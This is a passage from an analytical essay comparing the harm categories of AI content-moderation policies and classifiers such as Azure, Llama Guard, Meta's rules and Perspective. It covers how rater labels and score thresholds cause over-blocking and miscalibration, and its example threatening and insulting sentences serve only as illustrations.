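Every list has something on self-harm, but this only partly overlaps with psychological harm. A self-harm category covers text about people injuring themselves, whatever its effect on the reader. A nightly message telling a lonely teenager that everyone has a nicer time without her falls outside the category because it doesn't mention self-injury.

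Some of the text in these categories comes from people who need help. OpenAI's "self-harm/intent" category covers messages in which people say they are harming themselves or intend to. Flagging these messages is useful if the application responds with a crisis line number, but if it only blocks them, the person in trouble gets an error.

Microsoft lists personal experiences of self-harm under both low severity, alongside seeking professional help, and medium severity, alongside wishes and fantasies about suicide. The default setting blocks medium severity, so by that wording it would block a message from a user confiding that they wish they were dead.

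The AI companies' lists mostly use the word "bullying" for distress that other people cause, and it appears under three of Azure's four categories. Google's ShieldGemma guideline on harassment covers "malicious, intimidating, bullying, or abusive content targeting another individual". These definitions describe the language but not its effect on the person who receives it.

AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* summarises an earlier version of the MLCommons taxonomy, in which hate included derogatory speech, speech that "causes emotional harm" and speech that encourages violence. That single category covered offence, psychological harm and something close to threat. MLCommons now defines hateful responses as those that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics", which an annotator can apply to a text without guessing how anyone felt.

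The full AILuminate standard mentions psychological abuse as an example of a non-violent crime, but Llama Guard's version of the same list leaves it out. AILuminate also tests chatbots with single prompts instead of sustained conversations, so it would miss a chatbot that wore somebody down over several weeks.

Of the policies covered here, Meta's bullying rules come closest to the legal idea of psychological harm. Meta bans repeated unwanted contact, even if none of the messages is rude. It also bans urging a specific person to commit suicide, and it removes mass harassment of people at particular risk, such as minors and dissidents. Private individuals get more protection than public figures, and children get the most, because Meta recognises that bullying can affect them more.

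Some of these rules apply only if the target complains. A private adult can report a post and have it removed for "neutral or positive physical descriptions", so "lovely legs" breaks the rule if the woman it describes reports it. Meta requires the report as evidence that she feels bullied. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that technology can have more trouble detecting bullying than other violations because bullying is so personal. Violations of this rule are even harder to detect, because the target's objection is part of the violation and no classifier can find that objection in the words of the post.

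### Threats

OpenAI has no separate category for threats. A text counts as "harassment/threatening" only if it is harassment that "also includes violence or serious harm towards any target". Read literally, this requires harassing language as well as violence, and "Lovely garden. I'll call on Thursday, when your husband is away" contains neither. ShieldGemma's guideline also gives physical threats as examples of harassment, but it includes the word "intimidating", which makes the garden message more likely to be caught.

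Azure's violence category covers much more than threats. It includes language about actions meant to hurt or kill "someone or something", as well as weapons, terrorism and stalking. Threats are therefore rated on the same scale as battle scenes and advice on injuring an animal, and an operator can't tell from a high score whether anyone is in danger. Even this broad wording doesn't cover the devotional phrase for which Al Zabir's sentence got the highest violence rating, so that block was a classifier error that rewriting the policy would not have prevented.

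Llama Guard's treatment of threats depends on which of Meta's pages a developer copies. The model card lists "threats, intimidation" under non-violent crimes, presumably because making a threat involves no physical violence. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* offers a longer description of the same category for developers to put in the prompt, which covers fraud, theft, drugs, weapons and hacking but not threats. A developer who uses the longer text therefore gives the model no written rule on threats. That text also widens the hate category to include negative stereotypes of any kind.

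Most of Llama Guard's crime definitions cover responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" a crime. This wording suits a chatbot that a user asks for help, but it is awkward for threats, because a person who threatens a neighbour is committing a crime more than encouraging one.

Meta's social networks have a separate policy on threats, and it is broader than the American legal definition. Meta counts statements that represent "an intention, aspiration or call for violence against a target", so hoping aloud that somebody will get hurt can qualify. The rules then vary with the severity of the violence and the identity of the target:

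- Meta bans threats that could lead to death, whoever the target is.
- For threats of serious injury, credibility matters only if the target is a public figure or a group without a protected characteristic.
- For less severe violence, a private adult has to report the threat.

In the policy's introduction, Meta acknowledges that people often threaten violence casually and says it tries to consider language and context. Some of the rules that follow are hard to reconcile with this. "My sister beat me at chess again. I'll strangle her" is the kind of casual remark Meta describes, yet the rule on threats that could kill has no exception for jokes, though it does have exceptions for raising awareness and for certain threats against terrorists. A reviewer who starts from the rules may therefore remove a message that one who starts from the introduction will leave up.

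Meta's test for veiled threats requires both a threat signal and a contextual signal. A threat signal is something in the statement itself, such as a hint that the writer knows the target's address or daily movements. The contextual signal is present if the target reports the statement, the target is a child, or someone with local knowledge confirms that violence could be imminent. The garden message contains a threat signal, and the woman's report would supply the contextual one. A gardener's customer would have no reason to report the same words, so they would stay up. Of the policies in the table, only Meta's includes a written method for distinguishing a veiled threat from the same words used innocently.

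### Who counts as a target of hate

Whether a policy classes a statement as hate depends partly on which characteristics it protects. One of Microsoft's examples of medium-severity hate is a claim that old people should not be hired and need to stay in nursing homes. OpenAI's definition of hate leaves out age, and OpenAI classes hateful content about unprotected groups, such as chess players, as harassment. Llama Guard also leaves out age and has no harassment category, so the claim breaks none of its rules. Meta's hateful conduct policy protects age only in combination with another protected characteristic.

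Content policies are just as inconsistent in how they classify insults about weight. Azure includes body size under hate, OpenAI's categories would class such an insult as harassment, Meta's platform rules treat it as bullying, and Llama Guard has no category for it.

The definition of hate speech in Google's sample prompt for ShieldGemma matches OpenAI's word for word, including the list of eight characteristics. The two classifiers could still disagree about a given text, because each company trained its own model. OpenAI's classifier also reports threatening hate as a separate result, while ShieldGemma has a single hate category.

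Most of these definitions don't clearly cover polite exclusion, the case Waldron cared about most. "People of your faith would be happier in another town" doesn't obviously demean or dehumanise anyone, so Llama Guard's wording may not cover it. Meta's policy explicitly bans calls to exclude a protected group from places, jobs or political life, so it would probably cover the shop-door notice. It makes exceptions for cases such as single-sex bathrooms and arguments about who should serve in the military.

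Companies also change their definitions. The change log for Meta's hateful conduct policy shows that an earlier version banned saying "I hate", "I can't stand" or "I don't like" about a protected group. The current list of banned expressions includes only those suggesting that the group makes the writer sick, although the introduction still mentions contempt. Meta also now allows people to call others mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. A classifier trained on the old rules would now over-block, because some of the text it flags would have become acceptable.

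### Quotation, history and fiction

Many of the texts that are hardest to classify mention abuse without committing it, and whether flagging them is wrong depends on the policy's exceptions. Meta allows slurs when people quote them to condemn them or use them about themselves, provided the intention is clear. Where it is unclear, Meta says it "may remove content." Under the AILuminate standard, by contrast, annotators treat truly ambiguous text as benign. The standard also allows fiction and educational accounts of hateful views.

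Microsoft's exceptions conflict with its severity levels. It lists educational content under "safe" in every category, and historical content in every category except self-harm. But it also rates a slur quoted in a research paper or dictionary as low severity, and historical references to the Holocaust "without endorsement or glorification" as medium severity for violence. Under that medium rating, the default filter should block a school history lesson about the Holocaust.

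Microsoft's labels for its severity settings appear to be reversed. The setting that flags everything from low severity upwards is labelled "least restrictive", and the one that flags only high severity is labelled "most restrictive". An operator trying to reduce over-blocking may therefore choose the setting that flags the most content.

OpenAI exempts sex education from its sexual category but does not exempt journalism from its violence category, which covers any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". A report on an earthquake fits that definition. If a newspaper's software deletes the report because of the flag, the newspaper has over-blocked even though the classifier applied its category correctly, because the newspaper's own policy allows news. OpenAI's advice to treat scores as signals therefore makes sense, since its categories describe what a text contains and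 customers decide what to allow.

### One sentence under three policies

The sentence "Nobody would miss you if you disappeared" could be a classmate's insult, a push towards suicide, a kidnapper's veiled threat, or a friend telling an exhausted host to slip off to bed. The verdicts below are based on the policies' published wording, and trained classifiers may behave differently.

Azure's policy blocks the sentence under any of the hostile readings. It would be bullying or intimidation, which Microsoft rates as medium severity whether the category is hate, violence or self-harm. The categories only vaguely indicate what is wrong with the message.

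Llama Guard's classification depends on how the sentence is read. If it is read as an insult, it is safe, because Llama Guard has no category for insults. If it is read as encouragement to commit suicide, it is unsafe under the self-harm category. If it is read as a threat, it is unsafe according to the model card, but no rule in the longer description in Meta's developer guide covers it.

Meta protects private individuals from content "rejecting the existence of an individual", but whether Facebook removes such a post depends on who the target is. A post about a child should come down, while one about a private adult stays up until that person reports it. A post about a famous politician would stay up unless reviewers read it as a call for suicide or death.

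The friend's version is harmless under all three policies, but only Meta's process has a good chance of classifying it correctly, because the host would never report it. The other two processes rely on a guess from seven words.

### Few categories or many

Much of the disagreement comes from the lists' different purposes. AI developers worry mainly about what a model might help people do, so their lists cover weapons, hacking and fraud at length. AILuminate's hazards are also meant as a minimum for every region, and its drafters expected some developers to be stricter. Leaving out rudeness makes sense for a minimum standard, but much less for a comment section, where rudeness is most of the problem.

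For *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) needed a single list of categories to compare 33 moderation systems. They rejected some existing lists as incomplete and others, with more than 50 categories, as too granular. They also objected to lists that had several categories for cyberattacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment combined. Their own list has eleven categories, three of which come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has no separate category for harassment or for threats.

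They also left hate speech out of their test of AI responses. Prompts containing hate speech are mostly statements rather than requests, and a model that replies tends to agree without adding new harmful information. Leaving them out is reasonable if the only concern is harmful information, but a chatbot that agrees with a user's contempt for the family next door does something wrong even if it adds no information.

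There is a good case for using a few broad categories. People can often agree that a message is unacceptable without agreeing why, so the AILuminate standard has annotators decide only whether a response breaks a rule, without choosing which. Annotators would agree that the message combining a threat over a stolen bike with the word "muppet" belongs under a broad heading such as "abuse". Broad categories also leave fewer gaps. For example, ShieldGemma's wording on harassment is loose enough to cover kinds of cruelty that it does not list.

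Broad categories cause problems when the operator wants to do something other than block. A threat may need an urgent call to someone, a suicidal message a kind reply, and swearing no response at all, but software can't select the right response from one score that covers all three. Broad categories also force operators to loosen rules they may want to keep. A debating forum that uses Azure and wants to allow heated insults has to relax the hate filter, which will also let through some prejudice. A bank that removes non-violent crimes from Llama Guard's prompt, so that it can train staff to recognise fraud, also removes the rule on threats.

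MLCommons deals with part of this by labelling sexual content and specialised advice as "contextual" hazards, which an operator can leave out where they don't apply. Rudeness has no comparable label because it was never on the list of hazards.

Narrow categories have a cost that bears directly on over-blocking. Suppose a list has *k* categories, each of which wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable texts. If the mistakes are independent, the share of acceptable texts with at least one wrong flag is

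1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* at 1%, four categories give 3.9% and thirteen give 12.2%. If the mistakes in every category fall on the same texts, the figure stays at 1% regardless of the number of categories. Real mistakes probably overlap considerably, because a text full of alarming words may trigger several categories at once. The true figure is therefore likely somewhere in between.

Adding categories increases false blocks only if a flag in any category triggers a block. If an operator logs profanity, sends harassment to a human moderator and blocks only threats, its false-positive rate for blocking is the rate for the threat category alone, which is 1% in this example. Adding a fourteenth category wouldn't change that rate.

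## How labels and training merge the three

Developers train small classifiers such as Detoxify to predict how paid raters answered a question about each comment, without giving the classifier a written policy. What the classifier treats as toxic therefore depends on the question, who the raters were and how the developers combined their answers. Each of these choices can merge offence, psychological harm and threat.

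### The question the raters answer

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would probably make someone leave the conversation. Besides its main toxicity score, Perspective offers separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content.

The definitions of these attributes are short and loose. The documentation for *perspective package*, an add-on for the programming language R, reproduces several of them. An insult can be any "negative comment towards a person", which, read literally, includes a bad restaurant review that names the chef. A threat "describes an intention to inflict pain, injury, or violence" against someone. That wording covers "My sister beat me at chess again. I'll strangle her", and it might also cover a newspaper's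 account of somebody else's threat. The definition leaves out the courts' test of whether the target would take the words seriously.

None of the six attributes covers psychological harm. The part of the main definition about leaving the discussion comes closest, but it concerns what readers do, and a lonely teenager may keep reading cruel messages despite being harmed by them.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes a Jigsaw template in which raters mark a comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or unsure, then separately rate identity attack, insult, profanity and threat on three-point scales. The merging happens in the toxicity question, because a swear word, an insult or a death threat is reason enough to answer "toxic".

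### "And" in public, "or" in the instructions

Under the public definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw's rating scheme joined the two conditions with "or", so raters could label a comment toxic if it met either one.

The difference can be large. In an invented example, 20 of 100 comments are rude, 12 are likely to drive people away and 8 are both. The public definition covers only the 8 that are both, while the rating scheme covers all that are either, which is 20 + 12 − 8 = 24. A classifier that learned its labels perfectly would therefore flag 16 comments that the definition leaves out. For an operator using the public definition as its policy, that is 16 of the 92 acceptable comments, a false-positive rate of 17%, and more training on the same labels wouldn't reduce it.

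Rude content does not always make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so some toxic content evidently keeps people reading. They conclude that Jigsaw treated a reaction that varies between readers as a property of the text.

It is less clear how many of Perspective's labels the "or" affected. Goyal and colleagues, most of whom worked at Jigsaw, quote a definition from a 2018 template that keeps the two conditions together. Jigsaw published only part of its rating procedure, so outsiders can't tell which ratings followed which wording. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* service avoids the problem by dropping the second condition. It defines toxic content as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, which makes it openly a measure of offence.

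### A comment on its own

Perspective scores a short text without information about who wrote it, who it was sent to, or what came before, so the message about the lovely garden gets the same score whether a gardener or a stalker sent it.

*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that raters judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they had contextual information. Context can show that an apparent insult was a joke between friends, but it can also reveal that a bland remark is sarcastic or hostile. Scoring sentences without context therefore causes misses as well as false positives, and adding context may not reduce the total number of flags.

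Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and to report when that information is missing. They acknowledge that this would reduce privacy, because the service would have to hold more data about people who are often already vulnerable.

### From votes to a score

Jigsaw built the Civil Comments dataset from comments on a news-commenting platform that had shut down, and 3 to 10 people rated most of them. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that if 7 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, a system trained on the data might predict a 70% chance that a reader will find it toxic.

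The usual way to train such a system is to penalise wrong predictions. If *y* is the share of raters who said yes and *p* is the program's prediction, a standard penalty is

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

For a given comment, this is smallest when *p* equals *y*. So the ideal score is the share of raters who would object, which is different from how serious the objection is. If nine raters in ten notice a mildly rude remark, its ideal score is 0.9. If only three in ten recognise a veiled threat, the ideal score is 0.3. (Perspective's actual scores didn't track rater agreement even this well, according to Hartmann and colleagues.)

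*Toxicity Score Examples*, published by the software company Protecto, gives "You're really dumb, aren't you?" a toxicity score of 0.96 and "If you make this mistake again, I will kill you" a score of 0.83. A filter with a toxicity threshold of 0.9 would block the insult and let the death threat through. The separate threat scores rank them correctly, with 0.00 for the insult and 0.81 for the death threat. These few examples from the company can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a toxicity score doesn't measure how dangerous a message is.

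Researchers often simplify the votes further. A script from the Community Data Science Collective converts each label in a set of rated comments to yes or no, with a cut-off of 0.5. If two of five raters marked a comment as a threat, the script records it as not a threat.

### Threats in the Wikipedia data

The best-known training set in this field consists of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which Jigsaw released in 2017 for a public competition. Its training file has 159,571 comments and six labels, and a comment can have several labels at once. Detoxify's developers used this dataset.

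| Label | Comments | Share of all comments | Share that also have the toxic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 15,294 | 9.6% | |
| Obscene | 8,449 | 5.3% | 94% |
| Insult | 7,877 | 4.9% | 93% |
| Severe toxic | 1,595 | 1.0% | 100% |
| Identity hate | 1,405 | 0.9% | 93% |
| Threat | 478 | 0.3% | 94% |

More than a third of the toxic comments (5,666) have no other label, so the general label covers much that the specific ones don't describe. Threats make up only 3% of the toxic comments, so a program trained to recognise toxicity learns mostly from examples of rudeness.

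Training a separate threat detector on these data is difficult. A program that never predicted a threat would be right 99.7% of the time, so accuracy is almost useless for judging whether a detector works. About 63% of the few threats also have the obscene label, and 64% have the insult label, so the detector learns to treat swearing as evidence of a threat. Polite threats like the one about the garden are rare in the data, and a detector can easily fail to learn to recognise them.

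The rarity of threats also makes false positives a larger share of threat flags. Suppose a detector misses 20% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of other comments. If threats make up 0.3% of all comments, the precision formula from the first section gives about 19%, so roughly four in five threat flags are wrong.

Testing the detector is hard for the same reason. If its developers set aside a tenth of the comments for testing, they get about 48 of the 478 threats. A measured miss rate of 20% then has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Developers can give the threats extra weight in training, which makes the detector catch more of them, but this usually raises its false-positive rate and doesn't add any new kinds of threat.

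According to the *perspective package* documentation, Jigsaw's models for the finer attributes of threat, insult, profanity and identity attack were experimental, trained on less data and tested less thoroughly than the main toxicity model.

Some of the labels in the Wikipedia data are also doubtful. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) had data-science students, mostly from Eastern Europe, relabel 1,983 of the comments for *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*. Of the comments that Jigsaw's raters had called toxic, the students found 155 neither toxic nor vulgar. The researchers reread 50 of these and judged 14 plainly harmless and 12 debatable. Another 8 were toxic only under a broader definition than the researchers' own, such as one that counts accusing someone of lying.

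Pachinger and colleagues deliberately chose milder cases, taking comments with only the toxic label or only the insult label, so their figures don't give an error rate for the whole dataset. Still, comments with only the toxic label are a large group, and every harmless one among them trains a classifier to over-block. The students also disagreed with one another, often about remarks aimed at things instead of people. One Wikipedia user told another that "your edits are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous", which could be an insult to the editor or harsh criticism of the edits.

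### Hate speech and offensive language

Researchers had noticed a similar problem with hate speech before toxicity became the standard term. Word-based detectors classified any message containing a listed slur as hate, and trained classifiers didn't separate hate from ordinary offensive language either. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues collected tweets containing words from a list of hate terms for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), and asked crowdworkers to sort a sample into hate speech, language that was only offensive, and neither.

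The extra label helped, but the line between hate speech and merely offensive language varied with the group targeted. Davidson and colleagues found that racist and homophobic tweets were more likely to be classified as hate speech, while sexist tweets were generally classified as offensive. Under a policy that protects sex as well as race, some of those sexist tweets would count as missed hate speech. Hateful tweets without an explicit slur were also harder to classify.

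Later models still struggle to reproduce this three-way distinction. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts that crowdworkers had labelled hate, offensive or normal. Models trained on all of its training data reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 0.72. GPT-5-chat, a general model, reached 0.62. The test measures agreement with these crowdworkers, so GPT-5-chat may have scored lower only because it drew the line between hate and offence somewhere else.

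Pooling datasets to get more examples is difficult because the labels often don't match. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six public datasets and tested Perspective on them. They concluded that researchers used many different definitions for equivalent concepts, which made most of the datasets incompatible.

In Latent Hate, another dataset in the *SMARTER* experiments, "Threatening and Intimidation" is one of six kinds of implicit hate. In the Wikipedia data, threat is a separate label and needn't involve a protected group. A man's threat to his former wife could therefore be labelled a threat in the Wikipedia data and "not hate" in Latent Hate. If a developer merged "threat" with "hate" and "not hate" with "acceptable", the classifier would learn from contradictory examples.

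### Why raters disagree

Raters give different answers even when they share a dataset and a set of instructions. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, first asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is toxic, hateful or offensive. "Toxic" produced the widest range of answers. Of those asked about it, about 60% mentioned insults, a third attacks on identity, about 19% profanity, 16% threats and around 10% off-topic or unconstructive comments. The researchers chose "toxic" for their main survey because people understood it so broadly.

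In that survey, 17,280 people in the United States each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and all five gave the same rating for only 15% of them. They agreed even less about why a comment was toxic. All five chose the same set of categories for just 0.4% of the comments they all considered toxic. Median agreement on categories (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

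These figures make disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. Kumar and colleagues used Perspective scores to select more comments that people were likely to disagree about. Their test for agreement on categories was also strict. If four people chose "insult" and "profanity" and the fifth chose only "insult", the comment counted as a disagreement. But some of the disagreement is about the concepts themselves. One comment labelled "threat" told members of the "Deep State" to jump off the Brooklyn Bridge. The writer was urging people to kill themselves, not announcing an intention to hurt them, so a court applying the American definition would probably not consider it a threat.

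Personal experience affected the ratings. With other traits held constant, people who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic compared with people who hadn't, and LGBTQ participants had 1.64 times the odds of other participants. People who had witnessed such content had 0.78 times the odds of those who hadn't. Former targets may recognise harm that others overlook, or they may react to comments that are harmless in context. The survey doesn't show which. Either way, training a classifier on the average vote gives their judgement no more weight than anyone else's.

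*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined the beliefs behind such differences. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters in both studies judged separately how offensive and how racist each post was.

The clearest differences concerned posts hostile to Black people. In the first study, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). More traditional raters found swearing more offensive (0.25), even in harmless posts such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt", but they did not find it more racist. A single question about toxicity would have mixed these two reactions.

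The differences were smaller for posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Conservative raters in the second study tended to find these posts more offensive and more racist. Sap and colleagues had expected white raters to judge the dialect more harshly than Black raters, but found no such difference. Recruiting more Black raters may therefore do less than hoped to stop classifiers from flagging the dialect.

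They also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings. For the anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot. A correlation measures only how similarly two sets of scores rank posts, so this result alone doesn't establish that Perspective scored racist posts too low.

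Goyal and colleagues tested whether raters' identity affects their ratings by giving 25,500 news comments to three groups: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control group who were neither. Each comment got five ratings from each group. The average toxicity ratings of the African American and control groups differed by at least one point on 12.4% of comments. Their insult ratings differed by that much on 8.5% of comments, and their threat ratings on only 0.5%.

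The high agreement on threats comes mostly from easy cases, since nearly every comment in an ordinary news discussion is obviously not a threat. The toxicity scale also had an extra point, which leaves more room for large differences between raters. When Goyal and colleagues compared odds instead, threats showed the largest gap of any label. The African American group's odds of calling a comment a threat were 1.4 times those of the control group, while for toxicity there was no significant difference. Ratings of doubtful threats may therefore depend heavily on who is rating.

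Adding more raters solves only part of this. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues, the average of five ratings came within 10% of the ten-person average for 78% of comments. More ratings reduce the effect of chance, but if the raters all have a similar background, the average will reflect that group's view.

### The case for one score

A single score has advantages. Most operators have to make one decision about each comment, and one number is enough to sort a queue. A shared score also lets researchers compare their results with earlier studies, which Hartmann and colleagues give as one reason Perspective spread. The categories also overlap. In the Wikipedia data, a perfect toxicity classifier would catch 449 of the 478 threats without a separate threat detector.

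Separate detectors would also require much more labelling. If threats make up 0.3% of comments, finding 5,000 of them by random sampling means reading about 1.7 million comments, and with five raters each that is more than 8 million judgements. Developers can search for likely threats instead, but they will mostly find ones containing the words they searched for. Kumar and colleagues also warn that models for individual categories may not satisfy users with different views, since people agree more readily that a comment is toxic than on why it is.

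The overlap argument works in only one direction, because 94% of the threats are toxic but only 3% of the toxic comments are threats. An operator that uses the toxicity score to catch threats will also block many rude comments that aren't threats, which is over-blocking if its policy allows rudeness.

Agreement on the general label can also hide different judgements, as when one rater calls a comment toxic because it swears and another because it threatens someone. Sap and colleagues had to ask about both vulgarity and racism to see that traditional raters objected to the vulgarity of a post and not to any racism. But the low agreement that Kumar and colleagues found shows that separate categories also need clear definitions and trained raters.

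The cost argument is strongest for rare categories such as threat. It is weaker for insult and profanity, because Jigsaw's raters were already answering separate questions about them. Even so, Hartmann and colleagues found that later research generally kept only the toxicity score. They would prefer several instruments, each measuring one concept, but haven't estimated the cost.

A single number works reasonably well for deciding which comments a moderator should read first, because the moderator then sees what is wrong with each one. It works much less well for automatic blocking, where nobody checks whether the classifier found an insult or a death threat.

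## How a score becomes a block

An operator has to know what the score means before choosing a threshold. The published explanations conflict for Perspective, the most studied of these classifiers.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Perspective's documentation, which a user quoted in a GitHub thread, calls the score a probability. In its example, a toxicity score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" would mean that 8 out of 10 people perceive it as toxic. Many researchers have accepted this reading. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) repeats the example, and *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean 7 people in 10. Hartmann and colleagues reject it, arguing that the score doesn't correspond to severity, prevalence or agreement among raters.

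In Kumar and colleagues' survey of social media comments, Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, yet everyone who rated the comment found it not at all toxic. Among comments scoring 0.9 or more, raters agreed with Perspective only about half the time. Part of that disagreement comes from the researchers' strict definition, which counted a comment as toxic only if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic".

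Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, had five trained annotators each label the same 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. The tweets were spread evenly across Perspective's range of scores. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only a 20% probability of being labelled toxic by a majority of the annotators. The most lenient annotator marked 12 tweets as toxic and the strictest marked 103, which was still far fewer than the scores implied.

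A higher score generally means a higher chance of abuse, but Vidgen and colleagues warn that a doubled score doesn't mean that abuse is twice as likely or twice as strong. An operator with 1,000 comments scoring 0.7 also can't assume that 700 of them are toxic. Among 1,000 election tweets with that score, about 200 would have been toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so anything after that point in a long comment did not affect its score. Perspective's published documentation did not mention this limit.

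### The even split and the real world

Perspective's scores run high partly because of how Jigsaw normalised them. It used isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to convert raw scores into the rates of toxicity observed in labelled data. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) cite this step as their reason for treating the score as a probability. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, the labelled data were half toxic and half non-toxic. A score of 0.7 would then mean a 70% chance of toxicity in a collection with that mix, which hardly any comment section has. Because toxic sentences are fairly rare online, Gehman and colleagues had to oversample them.

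It is possible to correct for the difference. Let *s* be a score that is accurate for an even split, and *v* the share of toxic texts that the operator really receives. If the toxic and non-toxic texts otherwise resemble those in the balanced set, the probability that a text with score *s* is toxic is

*vs* / [*vs* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *s*)].

When *v* is one half, this probability equals *s*. When 10% of texts are toxic, a score of 0.7 means a 21% probability that the text is toxic. When 1% are toxic, the same score means 2.3%, and even a score of 0.99 means only 50%. The 21% is close to what Vidgen and colleagues found, but this may be a coincidence, because their annotators may also have been stricter than Jigsaw's raters about what counts as toxic.

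The share of blocks that are correct also depends on how rare violations are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 texts violate an operator's policy, and the classifier flags 80% of violations and 5% of acceptable texts. It then flags 80 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable texts, so 80 of its 575 flags, about 14%, are correct. If the operator blocks every flagged text, it blocks about six acceptable texts for every violation it stops.

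On a test set where half the items are violations, the same classifier would have a precision of 94%. In the operator's traffic, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.8%, with no loss of detection, for even half the flags to be correct.

### When any category can trigger the block

An operator that blocks a text whenever any category fires adds up the mistakes of all of them. For thirteen categories that each wrongly flag 0.5% of acceptable texts, the earlier formula for independent mistakes gives a combined rate of

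1 − 0.995^13 ≈ 6.3%.

That is about 625 of the 9,900 acceptable texts, compared with about 50 if the mistakes all fall on the same texts. An operator can learn where its combined rate falls between these two figures only by measuring it on its own traffic.

A single score can also hide an any-category rule. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of how removing toxic posts distorts online discussion, used the highest category score from OpenAI's service as its toxicity score. This was a reasonable way to compare the service with Perspective, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.72. But a blocking system that applied a threshold to that maximum would block a post whenever any category score passed the threshold, and would no longer record which one did.

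Separate thresholds help because the operator can raise the threshold for a category that produces many mistakes and leave the others alone. But if errors are independent, reducing the combined false-positive rate to 0.5% would require a rate of about 0.04% in each of the thirteen categories, and thresholds that high would probably miss many violations.

Assigning different actions to different categories can reduce over-blocking further. If only two of the thirteen categories trigger a block, the operator blocks about 99 acceptable texts instead of 625. Mistakes in the other eleven could still send up to about 530 acceptable texts to a moderator, but none would be removed without human review.

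Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes a gentler way to act on a single score. If a comment scores above the default threshold of 0.8, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, the software holds it for a moderator, who sees the score and decides whether to publish it. A false positive therefore means some extra effort for the commenter and perhaps a delay.

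Protecto's *Scoring System* suggests warning users above a toxicity score of 0.6, blocking above 0.85, and asking for human review if the insult score exceeds 0.7 or the identity-attack score exceeds 0.5. Using a lower threshold for a milder action makes sense, but the block still depends on the general toxicity score, which can be higher for an insult than for a death threat.

### Calibration and what it can't change

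A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* with the standard example that, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. They found that modern networks were more accurate than older ones but overconfident.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands. This average can hide the mistakes that cause over-blocking. Suppose 95% of texts fall in perfectly calibrated bands, and the other 5%, all with high toxicity scores, fall in bands that are off by 0.5. The expected calibration error is only 0.025, although the classifier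 is badly miscalibrated on most of the texts it might block. Guo and colleagues also define maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, which would be 0.5 here.

Their preferred remedy was temperature scaling. It divides a classifier's raw outputs by a positive number *T*, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose *T* by finding the value that best fits a fresh set of labelled texts. For a classifier that answers yes or no, an original probability *p* becomes

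*p*^(1/*T*) / [*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)].

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, 0.6 becomes 0.55 and 0.1 becomes 0.25, while 0.5 stays the same. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that guard models are overconfident too, and reported that temperature scaling can help.

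Temperature scaling does not change what a system blocks at a threshold of 0.5, because every score stays on the same side of the threshold. The classifier becomes less confident in its mistakes but still makes the same ones. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear recalibration method that always leaves the predicted class unchanged.

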